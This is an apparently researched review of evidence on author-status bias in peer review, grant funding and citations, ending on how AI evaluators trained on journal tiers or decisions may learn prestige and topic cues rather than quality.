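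Hilda Bastian examined the trial's data in PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* and became less confident about the size of the effect. She could find no analysis plan written in advance, and all three researchers were editors at the journal. Their main analyses also counted "rejected, but welcome to resubmit" as a success, and one of the prestige results was significant only under that definition.

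Two conferences used a tighter design, in which some reviewers of each submission saw names and others didn't. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 530 abstracts submitted to a meeting of decision researchers. Reviewers who saw names rated submissions with senior co-authors higher, by about 0.19 standard deviations for each step in average academic rank. This advantage largely disappeared when names were hidden.

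They also checked whether names made the ratings more accurate, which matters for the argument that standing carries information about quality. Neither blinded nor unblinded ratings predicted how good the accepted talks were, but both predicted eventual publication about equally well. If reviewers used names as evidence of quality, doing so did not visibly improve their forecasts. The trial was better at detecting noise than bias, though. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other, and in UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), Pleskac called variation between reviewers "by far the biggest effect we measured".

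The other conference was WSDM 2017, on web search and data mining. Aczel and colleagues cite its experiment as evidence of status bias. Tomkins and colleagues randomly split the reviewers into a group that saw authors' names and a group that did not, and gave nearly all of the 500 papers two reviewers from each group. They used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, then asked how much a famous author or institution raised the odds of a positive score from a reviewer who saw the names, comparing papers with the same blinded score.

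| Paper has at least one author who is | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Famous (3 earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications) | 1.63 | 1.05 to 2.53 |
| At a top-50 university | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| At Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 2.10 | 1.31 to 3.35 |
| A woman | 0.78 | 0.55 to 1.11 |

These ratios may be too high, because the measure of quality is poor. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38. If famous authors do write better papers, adjusting for such a noisy score removes only part of that advantage, and the rest looks like an effect of fame. Reviewers who saw names also bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured papers from top institutions, so the two groups of reviewers may have wanted a given paper for different reasons. The ratios could also be too low, because even the reviewers who could look up the names received manuscripts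 without them.

### From an odds ratio to a training set

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. Suppose a paper by unknown authors has a 25% chance of a positive review, which is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. With an odds ratio of 1.63, an equally good paper by a famous author has odds of 0.54, which is a 35% chance (0.54 divided by 1.54). The confidence interval for the ratio gives a range of 26% to 46% for that chance.

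The same ratio adds a different number of points at other starting rates.

| Chance of a positive review without a famous author | With a famous author | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 90% | 94% | 4 points |

In a training set of 10,000 such reviews, all of papers with a 25% base rate, fame would turn about 160 negative labels into positive ones if 16% of the papers had a famous author, as at WSDM. That is less than 2% of the data, far too little to notice in a held-out accuracy of 68%. But all 160 errors favor famous authors, so a model that can detect fame can predict the labels better by using it.

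A conference bases its final decision on several reviews and a discussion. The WSDM trial stopped before the discussion began, so it did not measure how much the effect changed which papers were accepted.

### The weak and null results

Several careful studies found little or no effect. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract. Everyone in a field read the same text, but the stated authors worked at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one, or a less prestigious one abroad. On a scale from 4 to 20, the 99% confidence interval for the effect of these labels ran from −0.26 to 0.28 points. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether to accept the abstract for a conference, plausible odds ratios ranged from 0.68 to 1.35. The WSDM estimate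 of 1.58 for top universities is above that range, though the lower part of its confidence interval overlaps with it.

This is good evidence that an affiliation barely matters to people who have agreed to read an abstract closely and have nothing at stake. Nielsen and colleagues warn that the effect could be larger in real reviewing. They add that scientists may skip work from obscure places without reading it, which their survey could not detect.

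In medicine, Godlee and colleagues got the opposite of Blank's result. They sent one paper with eight planted errors to 420 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and 221 replied. Hiding the authors' names did not help reviewers find errors, but it roughly halved the odds that they recommended rejection. Bruce and colleagues pooled three medical trials in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* and got an odds ratio for rejection of 0.77, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.50, so hiding names could have made reviewers much less likely to recommend rejection or noticeably more likely.

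Bastian lists ten randomised trials at journals and notes that most found no effect. But many of them tested whether anonymity improves the quality of reviews or changes the overall rejection rate. A null result in these tests is weak evidence about whether famous authors have an advantage, because gains for some authors and losses for others can leave the average unchanged.

Before-and-after studies are easier to run, since a venue only has to change its policy, but they are harder to trust. The journal *Behavioral Ecology* published more papers with women as first authors after it began hiding names in 2001, but so did comparable journals that had not changed their policies. When the database conference SIGMOD began hiding names, one analysis found no change in the success of senior authors, but another applied a more standard statistical test to the same data and found a change. The evidence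 from the American Heart Association's annual meeting is more consistent with status bias. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) compares the years before and after the meeting began hiding authors' names, and Nielsen and colleagues report that reviewers had favoured American authors, and among those, authors at prestigious institutions, when names were visible.

### ICLR after 2018

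Developers train evaluators on ICLR's public record, as Konan and colleagues did. The conference used single-blind review until 2018, when it began hiding authors' names. Sun and colleagues studied the change across 5,027 papers in *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021). *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) reports their finding that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the switch. The drop is consistent with status bias, but the field and its reviewers were also changing in those years.

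At ICLR, a reviewer may know who wrote an anonymized paper because authors can post a public version, called a preprint, before the decision. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined papers with borderline scores, where a senior reviewer called an area chair has to decide. Among papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 percentage points lower in one half of the data and 1.6 points lower in the other. The gap was 3.4 points for papers with a preprint and 0.2 for papers without one.

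The statistical support for this is uneven. When Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels at random, gaps as large as the real one appeared often in both halves of the data. They then ran the same analysis on ICLR 2026, as they had committed to in advance, and found a gap of 2.8 points. Random shuffling produced a gap that large only about 3% of the time. Authors also choose whether to post a preprint, and confident authors with strong papers may choose differently from others.

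Ibrahim and colleagues then asked whether less prestigious authors had faced a higher bar. If they had, their accepted papers should have been better than other accepted papers with the same scores, and should have been cited more. Instead, they were cited slightly less. This doesn't rule out bias among the area chairs, because prestigious authors have more ways to publicise equally good work. The researchers think the chairs may be treating a known name as evidence of a paper's quality. Such a guess can be accurate on average, but double-blind review is meant to prevent it.

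For an evaluator trained on recent ICLR decisions, these figures are a better guide than the odds ratios from WSDM. They suggest that names account for a few percentage points among borderline papers, and for almost nothing where no preprint revealed who the authors were.

### Why the effects differ so much

Much of the variation in these results follows how strongly the name signals status. Rejection rates differed by 43 percentage points depending on whether reviewers saw the name of a Nobel laureate or a novice, who are about as far apart in status as two authors can be. Showing a university's name above an abstract barely changed ratings. The effect for famous authors at WSDM, who were known to many of their reviewers, falls in between.

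The size of the effect also depends on how close a paper is to the threshold. In the conversion table, the same odds ratio adds 12 points to the chances of a paper with even odds, but only 4 or 5 points to those of one that is nearly certain to succeed or fail. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted institutions into ten tiers of prestige and found the same pattern in the ratings of more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Among papers with an early preprint, moving up one tier raised the chance of an average rating of at least 4.5, close to the borderline, by 2.5 points. It raised the chance of reaching 2 or 7 by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. This is partly because most papers have middling ratings, so a small increase lifts more of them past a cutoff in the middle. Better papers from better institutions would also contribute. Still, a model trained only on clear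 acceptances and clear rejections should learn less favouritism than one whose training data includes borderline cases.

Differences between fields are harder to establish because the trials also differ in date, task and type of author. Economists were stricter with anonymous papers and the *BMJ*'s reviewers were more lenient, but orthopaedic reviewers, who are also in medicine, were stricter too. Nielsen and colleagues used one design in six fields and found little effect in any of them. Tomkins and colleagues suggest that affiliation may count for more at conferences than at journals, but nobody has tested this directly.

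### How often reviewers guess the author

Several trials checked how often reviewers knew who had written an anonymous paper.

| Venue | Share of reviewers or reviews that identified the authors despite blinding |
|---|---|
| *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, 1990 | 27% |
| *BMJ*, planted-error trial, 1998 | 26% |
| *BMJ*, trial on real submissions, 1998 | 42% |
| *American Economic Review*, 1991 | 46% |
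| *Functional Ecology*, 2019–2022 | just over half, at least in part |

The last figure combines two from Fox: about 60% of reviewers knew or suspected who the authors were, and about 90% of their guesses were wholly or partly right. Ecologists recognised each other by study site, organism, methods and references. Authors can also reveal themselves through carelessness. *Peer review practices by medical imaging journals* cites a check of two radiology journals in which 34% of supposedly anonymous manuscripts contained identifying details, such as an author's initials. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, blaming search engines in a statement reproduced in *Should the American Economic Review drop double-anonymous review?* (Robeyns, 2011).

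Trials understate the effect of names when reviewers correctly guess who wrote a paper. If half the reviewers in the anonymous group know the author anyway, and react as though the name were on the page, the trial will show only half the effect. In the *BMJ* trial, the odds ratio for rejection moved from about 0.5 to about 0.3 when the analysis left out reviewers who had identified the authors. That comparison is no longer randomised, however, since reviewers who recognise authors may differ in other ways. The trials therefore measure the effect of a policy of hiding names, which is smaller than the effect of reviewers actually not knowing who wrote the paper.

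Software can also guess who wrote an anonymous paper. An early program identified 40–50% of authors, and 80% of those with at least 100 earlier publications. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that language models can narrow down who probably wrote one, more often in medicine than in computer science, and that an author's prominence makes no difference. Evaluators built on such models may find the same clues to authorship in the papers they judge.

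### What stays in the labels

Hiding a name removes its direct effect on the people who can't see it, but others may still see it. At *Functional Ecology*, according to Bastian, editors were more likely to send a paper out for review if its authors came from a rich or English-speaking country. This happened before the reviewers' anonymity rules had any effect. A model trained on final decisions learns from both the editors' and the reviewers' choices.

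Anonymity also cannot undo the earlier advantages, such as better equipment, that helped to make a paper good. Zhao and colleagues' data compare papers by the average standing of their authors' institutions. Moving from the bottom tier to the top was associated with a rating 0.64 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, when a preprint had appeared before review, and 0.45 points higher when none had. About 70% of the advantage was therefore present without a preprint to reveal the names. Some of that must reflect quality, and some may reflect reviewers correctly guessing who wrote the paper.

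Reviewers' decisions may also reflect taste. Suppose reviewers who trained at large laboratories expect large experiments and mark down small ones, whether or not they see a name. A blinding trial compares reviewers who see names with reviewers who don't, so this preference affects both groups equally and the trial shows no bias from it. The preference still affects their decisions, and an evaluator trained on those decisions can learn it from the text of the papers alone.

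## Career and grant records: accumulated advantage and personal ties

A blinding trial measures how a name affects one decision. Over a career, though, each decision enters a record that later judges consult. If an early decision was lucky or biased, later judges can repeat it, and the person it favoured ends up with a record that looks like steady excellence.

Merton argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that famous scientists get more recognition than unknown scientists for comparable contributions. He named the pattern after a line in the Gospel of Matthew: "unto every one that hath shall be given". His evidence came largely from interviews with Nobel laureates. They described co-authored papers for which readers credited only the best-known author, and cases where two scientists made the same discovery and the more famous one got the credit. The laureates had gained from the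 effect, so they had little reason to invent it, but interviews cannot show how large it is.

Merton also explained how a small lead grows. Recognition brings better facilities, which help a scientist do better work. It also brings readers, because a familiar name helps people decide what to read. Readers are scarce, and in one survey that Merton cites, about half the reports in the core psychology journals were each read by no more than 1% of psychologists in the first couple of months.

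Fixed numbers of places make the problem worse. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Descartes, Molière and Proust never had one. Merton called this the phenomenon of the 41st chair: when places run out, people of nearly equal merit end up with very different standing. A conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions does the same thing every year. (Not everyone thinks the result is unjust. Strevens (2006), in *The role of the Matthew effect in science*, argues that the effect allocates credit fairly after all.)

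One piece of early luck can create a lasting gap between the grant records of equally able researchers. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally able and apply for the same first grant, which Anna wins by a coin toss. In every later competition, previous winners have a 40% chance of winning and everyone else has a 20% chance. After five more competitions, Anna has won 3.0 grants on average, counting the first, and Ben has won 1.3. An evaluator that attributed this gap to ability would be wrong about both of them, but it would still predict the next funding decision better than one that treated them as equals, because the funder favours previous winners.

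### Just above and just below a funding line

Testing whether real careers work like this requires comparing people who were equally good before one of them won. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants near the cutoff in a Dutch grant competition. The national research council scores recent PhDs who apply for an early-career grant of €250,000, and every winner has a higher score than every loser. Applicants one or two places above the cutoff are almost identical to those one or two places below it, so the grant itself should explain any large difference in what happens to them next. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

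| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. But publications and citations did not jump at the funding cutoff. The first grant had not made the winners measurably more productive, although it may have given them time to write better proposals.

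Part of the gap arose because many of the narrow losers didn't apply again. Among those who did apply, the table implies that about 44% of the narrow winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the narrow losers. If both groups had applied at the losers' rate of 40%, the 16-point gap in winning would have shrunk to about 8 points. This estimate is rough because people who reapply after a rejection are not a random sample of those rejected.

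A much larger replication found a smaller effect. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) examined 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26% of those who had won early funding later won again, compared with 15% of those who had not. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the evidence of any difference is fairly weak. Most of the raw gap therefore reflected differences between the applicants that existed before the first decision. These funders rarely used a strict cut-off, so the comparison near the line isolates the effect of early funding less well than the Dutch study did.

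Traag and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate the effect for all applicants, not only those near the funding cutoff. Earlier funding raised an average applicant's chance of applying again within five years from 29% to 36%, but it did not raise their review scores. The Matthew effect in these programmes therefore arose mainly because funded applicants were more likely to reapply, and reviewers added little or nothing to it.

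A researcher who gives up after one rejection leaves no second application in the training data, and auditing the later decisions won't reveal that anyone is missing. Data on the people who reapply can also be misleading. Near the funding line, rejected applicants who later reapplied had higher citation rates between applications than funded applicants who reapplied. Traag and colleagues think it more likely that, among the rejected, mostly those with strong records tried again than that rejection made applicants stronger.

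### Old papers and a new prize

Grants bring money as well as prestige, and money can improve the next paper. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, separated the two effects by looking only at papers that scientists had published before they won an honour. An honour cannot improve a paper already in print, so if other researchers start citing it more, they are responding to the author's new standing.

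The honour was appointment as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biomedical research. Azoulay and colleagues paired 3,636 papers that investigators had published before their appointment with papers by scientists who had won only early-career prizes. The papers in each pair came out in the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and had been cited at nearly the same rate until the appointment.

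After the appointment, citations to the two sets of papers barely diverged. Papers that were already at least three years old showed no visible gain. Papers from the year just before the appointment did gain, receiving about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, a period in which a typical comparison paper received 68. That would lift a paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals as in more prestigious ones, and it was larger on newer topics and for younger scientists. This fits the idea that readers rely on an author's standing when they are unsure about the work.

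The figure of 24 is open to some doubt, because a paper from the previous year has had little time to gather citations, so the matching is weakest where the effect is largest. The Institute's selectors may also have recognised promise in those recent papers that early citations did not yet show. Azoulay and colleagues checked whether elite scientists, the group from which the selectors came, were behind the extra citations, and found that they were not.

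Azoulay and colleagues also made the more usual comparison, using papers written after the appointment by scientists with similar track records. The investigators' papers received about 12% more citations. When the two papers in each pair also had to come from the same journal, the difference shrank by more than a third. They reasonably treat the journal as a control for quality, but where a paper appears also depends on editors' decisions. If editors favour the Institute's investigators, comparing papers within a journal hides that part of the advantage.

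### Names replaced by "et al."

Engineers who want to change how the internet works send proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which announces each one by email. Between 2000 and 2003, clerks who were short of time, mostly just before meetings, often replaced some of the authors' names in the announcements with "et al." The full list still appeared on the front page of the proposal. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) uses these omissions as an experiment to show where in the process a name can matter.

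Authors counted as high-status if they had ever chaired one of the body's working groups, a job similar to editing a journal. Proposals without such an author had a publication rate of about 5.5%. The rate was about 10 percentage points higher when a chair's name was visible. When "et al." hid the chair's name, that advantage shrank by 6.6 points, after subtracting the drop that ordinary authors saw when "et al." hid their names. The subtraction matters because proposals sent in a rush may be worse or get less notice anyway. The published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention* (2011), reports that names explain up to three-quarters of the status gap.

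The estimate depends on only 127 proposals with a hidden chair. When the analysis also included each author's earlier publications with the body, the effect of hiding a chair's name fell to about zero, and hiding a publication record had an effect instead. People who become chairs have usually published a lot, so the data can't show whether readers responded to rank or to a track record.

A chair's name had no effect on drafts that working groups had essentially commissioned, which members read anyway. The body went on to publish nearly half of these drafts. For unsolicited proposals, hiding a chair's name reduced the number of mailing lists that discussed the proposal, and discussion helps authors find mistakes and win support. The advantage may therefore owe little to lenient judging, since a known name brings a proposal more readers, whose comments help improve it.

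An AI evaluator reads everything it receives, so it doesn't need to ration attention in this way. But it learns from labels produced by a process that did. The published proposals from well-known authors may have ended up better because more people helped improve them, while good ideas from unknown authors expired unread and were recorded as failures.

### The same songs in eight histories

Nobody can rerun science to see whether the same papers would become famous again, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran parallel versions of a small music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 people, mostly visitors to a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some participants saw only the song and band names. The experimenters randomly divided the others among eight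 separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. These participants also saw how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose independently. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. When the experimenters listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and Watts (2009) got similar results from 2,930 participants with quite different tastes and backgrounds.

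Teenagers choosing free songs have less expertise than reviewers and less reason to take care, so the effect sizes don't carry over to science. But the experiment does show that early luck can decide success even when everyone chooses in good faith. The history of a single world is also hard to interpret, because a model's training data from that world would contain no evidence that another song could easily have come first.

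Luck of this kind does not necessarily harm a trained model. If each song's luck were independent, it would mostly cancel out over many songs, like the random error in reviewers' decisions. In science, however, luck affects people, laboratories and topics that appear repeatedly in the data. A group that was lucky once attracts money and students, writes more papers in its own recognisable style, and sits on more committees. Its luck then becomes a regular pattern that a model can learn from the text.

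### Ties on grant panels

Personal ties raise a similar problem. The *PLOS ONE* study by Teplitskiy and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher ratings to authors closer to them in the co-authorship network, but it had no separate measure of quality. Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) built such a measure for grants at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

A reviewer who works on the same subject as an applicant may want to see the subject funded, and may also understand the application better. Both could raise the applicant's chances, but they leave different traces. Favour helps good and bad applications alike, while better knowledge helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. With invented funding rates:

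| Reviewer | Strong applications funded | Weak applications funded |
|---|---|---|
| Works on another subject | 30% | 15% |
| Same subject, favour only | 35% | 20% |
| Same subject, better knowledge only | 40% | 5% |
| Same subject, both | 45% | 10% |

To tell these apart, Li needed to know how good the rejected applications were. At the NIH, applicants often propose work they have nearly finished, and they publish it whether or not they get the grant. In a 2013 draft, Li used a text search to link almost 100,000 applications to the papers that came out of them. Li counted only papers that appeared too soon for the grant money to have affected them, and used their citations to measure the quality of the applications.

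Li called an applicant and a reviewer related if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of "permanent" members. Permanent members serve four years and have more influence than temporary ones, though their scientific qualifications are similar. Comparing related and unrelated applicants would have confused ties with merit, because good applicants get cited more. In an appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li checks that the compared applicants were of similar quality.

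Each additional related permanent member on a panel raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. Panels were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when a permanent member knew the subject. The benefit of this knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from favouritism. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%.

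That balance depends on using citations to measure quality. Researchers in a well-connected subject may cite one another generously for the same reasons that they fund one another, which would make the panels' favour look like good judgment. Li also warns that a clubby field may discourage outsiders from entering, and this loss would not appear in any comparison of applicants.

Research on journals has found similar patterns. Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014) followed economics and finance journals as their editors changed. An editor's university colleagues published about twice as much in the journal during the editor's term as at other times, and their papers later received more citations than others. Carrell, Figlio and Lusher found that authors submitting to an economics journal got better evaluations from reviewers who had attended the same doctoral programme.

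In training data, ties like these make the labels for well-represented subjects both more accurate and more generous. A model will learn to judge those subjects more accurately than others, but also to score them higher, because an application's text shows its subject even when it doesn't reveal who knows whom.

### Whether favoured authors faced a lower bar

The editors' colleagues got more papers accepted, and those papers did well afterwards. Economists use this kind of evidence to test for favouritism, in what they call the outcome test. Simcoe and Waguespack take the reasoning from the economist Gary Becker. A committee that favours a group will accept weaker work from it, so the group's accepted work should do worse later. The same logic explains bias reversal in Rambachan and Roth's hiring example, where employees who had faced a stricter standard turned out to be more productive.

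When Simcoe and Waguespack applied the test to the internet standards body, the results depended on the source of the citations. In the body's own later documents, published proposals by chairs received more citations than other published proposals. In US patents there was no clear difference. In academic articles the chairs' proposals may have received fewer, but the estimates were too uncertain to tell. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that readers had used names as a fair guide to quality.

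Card and DellaVigna (2020) found that, at four leading economics journals, papers by authors with strong publication records later received more citations than papers by other authors that referees had recommended about as strongly. Taken at face value, this means the journals held prominent authors to a higher standard and rejected some of their papers that would have been cited more than some accepted papers by other authors.

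But fame also attracts citations. Suppose a journal requires a quality of at least 50 for famous authors' papers and at least 60 for everyone else's. If readers cited purely on quality, the weakest accepted papers by famous authors would receive about a sixth fewer citations than the weakest by others, and the test would reveal the favouritism. If famous authors receive a 20% citation bonus for equal work, the difference vanishes, and with any larger bonus the journal appears to be stricter with them. Azoulay and colleagues found a gain of about 35% for the most recent papers, or 24 citations on top of 68. They found almost no gain for older papers, and the scientists in their comparison group were already distinguished. A bonus large enough to reverse the test is therefore possible, but these results don't show that it always exists.

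The gap between inside and outside citations at the standards body supports the same conclusion. Chairs had a clear lead in citations from engineers there, who had reasons to cite a chair that had little to do with quality. That lead disappeared in citations from people writing patents, who had no stake in the chair's reputation.

Averages cause a separate problem, even with a perfect measure of quality. The test is about each group's weakest accepted papers, since the bar affects those. In this invented example, the journal accepts papers of quality 50 only if their authors are famous.

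| Quality of paper | Accepted from famous authors | Accepted from other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 5 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 10 | 0 (all rejected) |
| Average quality of accepted papers | 78 | 74 |

The famous authors' accepted papers are better on average even though the journal held them to a lower standard. The ten weak papers lower their average from 85 to 78, but the famous authors submitted so many excellent papers that it stays above the other authors' 74. Rambachan and Roth's example avoided this problem only because both groups of applicants had the same spread of ability.

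A better test compares papers close to the acceptance bar, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with borderline papers at ICLR. This solves the problem with averages, but fame still brings extra citations. If famous authors' borderline papers are nevertheless cited less than others', the bar was probably lower for them. If they are cited more, the reason could be a higher bar or the authors' fame.

### When the yardsticks share an advantage

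Developers who worry about biased acceptance decisions can check their evaluator against other measures, such as citations and journal rank. If all three agree, how reassuring that is depends on why they agree.

Suppose each measure is the sum of a paper's quality, its authors' standing and its own random error. For simplicity, assume quality and standing are unrelated and vary by the same amount. For comparison, suppose a second set of measures contains only quality and a larger random error, just large enough that a single measure tracks quality equally well in both sets.

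| Correlation | Measures share only quality | Measures share quality and standing |
|---|---|---|
| One measure with true quality | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two measures with each other | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Average of three measures with true quality | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Average of very many measures with true quality | close to 1.00 | 0.71 |

The measures that all reflect standing agree with each other twice as well as the others do, but they track quality no better. Combining them also helps less, because averaging cancels random errors but not the effect of standing, which is in every measure. Someone who could see only the second row would pick the wrong set.

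Real measures of research all partly reflect the researcher's standing, because they affect one another. Acceptance at a prestigious journal brings a paper more readers and therefore more citations, and citations and past grants then help to win the next grant. Sometimes official policy requires reviewers to consider standing. In Li's data, NIH reviewers scored applications on five criteria, including whether the applicant was well qualified and whether the applicant's institution could support the work. These are sensible questions for a funder, since a good plan can fail if the people or institution cannot carry it out. But a model trained on the resulting scores will learn to judge people and institutions as well as ideas, and a developer who wants it to judge only ideas cannot remove those other judgments afterwards.

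The same dependence affects models trained on journal rank or citation counts instead of decisions. A citation count contains less random error than an acceptance because it comes from many readers rather than two or three reviewers. But those readers still saw the authors' names, and they found the paper in a journal that had already accepted it.

A useful second measure would come from people who gain nothing by deferring to the authors and who didn't rely on the first decision. Patent citations at the standards body came closer to this than the engineers' citations did. But they may have measured something other than engineering quality, because a proposal can be excellent engineering and still be of no use to anyone filing a patent. When an independent measure differs from the committee's decisions, the committee may have been biased, or the measure may reflect a different kind of merit.

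## Models trained on journal rank and citation counts

Gong and colleagues trained evaluators on the rank of the journal that published an article. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts instead. Both teams say their models learned "scientific taste", the ability to tell which ideas deserve attention.

### Four tiers in eight fields

Gong and colleagues sorted journals from eight social sciences into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. The management scholars on the team ranked the 19 management journals themselves. In the other seven fields, experts nominated journals for each tier, and the team checked the nominations against citation metrics and the journal lists that tenure committees use. The team then gave each article its journal's tier.

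The evaluators read pitches of 120 to 150 words instead of the articles, which another language model had condensed. Each pitch gave the research question, the gap in earlier work and the claimed contribution, and left out the results, the authors and the journal. According to the main text, the pitches also left out methods, but the extraction instructions list the approach among the items to include, and one sample pitch describes a two-by-two experiment.

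The team fine-tuned three fairly small models for each field, using between 2,094 pitches (sociology) and 5,593 (economics). It tested them on 200 pitches per field (120 in management) from articles published after June 2025. Each tier supplied a quarter of the test pitches, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best model without this training |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
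| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

In management, the team also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate eight pitches each. Their individual ratings matched the journal's tier 36.2% of the time. When one tier got the most votes, as happened for 89 pitches, that tier was right 41.6% of the time. A panel of 174 junior researchers did about as well, at 40.8%. Eleven leading general models from March 2026, working from written criteria for novelty and usefulness, averaged 31.1%.

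The 59.2% is based on 120 pitches, so its margin of error is about 9 points either way. That is too wide to rank the four models fine-tuned for management, which scored between 55.0% and 59.2%, but the lead over the experts is real. The averaged predictions of two fine-tuned models scored 62.9% on the same 89 pitches.

Training a model to reason before assigning a tier worked less well, reaching 40.3% in management. Gong and colleagues think that examples convey editors' standards better than arguments do because those standards are tacit. A model that only associates certain subjects with certain tiers would also gain little from reasoning.

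### Confidence, shorter pitches and other fields

The team offers three further results as signs of genuine judgment. First, the models tend to be more confident when they are right. The most confident tenth of predictions were 94.6% accurate, averaged over all fields and models. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer an 80% chance. GPT-4.1-nano, the best calibrated of the three models, was off by 9 points on average, while an untrained GPT-5.5 was off by 63. But calibration varied, and the most accurate model in management was off by 36 points.

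Good calibration would let a journal act on the confident predictions and send the rest to people, as the team proposes. But the models are calibrated to journal tiers, so their calibration can't show what their predictions are based on. A model that identified journals by subject would be confident about a pitch on post-Soviet politics and unsure about one that ten journals might have published.

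In another test, the team cut the management pitches to 40 to 60 words. The largest fine-tuned model, GPT-4.1, fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The small model had evidently learned something about the longer format. Gong and colleagues conclude that the large model's judgment holds up without surface cues. But the shortened pitches keep their topic. One example still mentions gaming skills, résumés, hiring and team sports, which is enough information for a model that judges by topic.

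The team also tested the management models on pitches from the other seven fields. GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9%, and the three smaller models averaged between 32% and 33%. Comparing the smaller models with their untrained and fully trained versions shows how much of their training carried over.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on management | Trained on the field itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 27.6% | 33.3% | 65.0% |
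| GPT-4.1-nano | 25.9% | 33.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.0% | 32.4% | 58.1% |

Averaged over the seven fields, training on management added 6 to 7 points in other fields, while training on the field being judged added 33 to 37. So at most about a fifth of the benefit is general. If the models had mainly learned to spot a clear question or an important gap, more of that skill should have transferred, even though fields have their own standards and a good judge of management research might well misjudge sociology.

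### How a subject can give away a tier

Each article is labelled by its journal's tier, from "limited" at the bottom to "exceptional" at the top, regardless of the article's own quality. A model can therefore score well by identifying the type of journal a pitch came from. The team's supplementary tables suggest that this would often be easy.

| Field | Some journals in the top tier | Some journals in the bottom tier |
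|---|---|---|
| Psychology | *Annual Review of Psychology*, *Psychological Bulletin* | *Ecopsychology*, *Psychology of Religion and Spirituality* |
| Economics | *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* | *Post-Soviet Affairs*, *Agricultural Economics* |
| Sociology | *American Sociological Review*, *Annual Review of Sociology* | *Annals of Tourism Research*, *Scandinavian Journal of Hospitality and Tourism* |
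| Public administration | *Public Administration Review*, *Governance* | *Climate Policy*, *Local Government Studies* |

Both psychology journals in the top tier specialise in reviews of existing research, so surveying a literature strongly suggests that a pitch belongs to that tier. In sociology, a model that called every pitch about tourism "limited" would nearly always be right, however good the research was. The bottom tier is defined to include regional and specialised journals, and journals that belong to another field.

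The team did not examine which features the models rely on, so the claim that they use these hints is an inference from the lists. The detailed results for economics make it more plausible. The trained model can be compared with a hypothetical evaluator that cannot judge quality but recognises every journal in the two lower tiers by subject and chooses at random between the top two tiers.

| Tier of the 50 pitches | Correct: invented evaluator | Correct: trained model |
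|---|---|---|
| Exceptional | 25 (on average) | 23 |
| Strong | 25 (on average) | 39 |
| Fair | 50 | 37 |
| Limited | 50 | 40 |
| Total of 200 | 150 (75%) | 139 (69.5%) |

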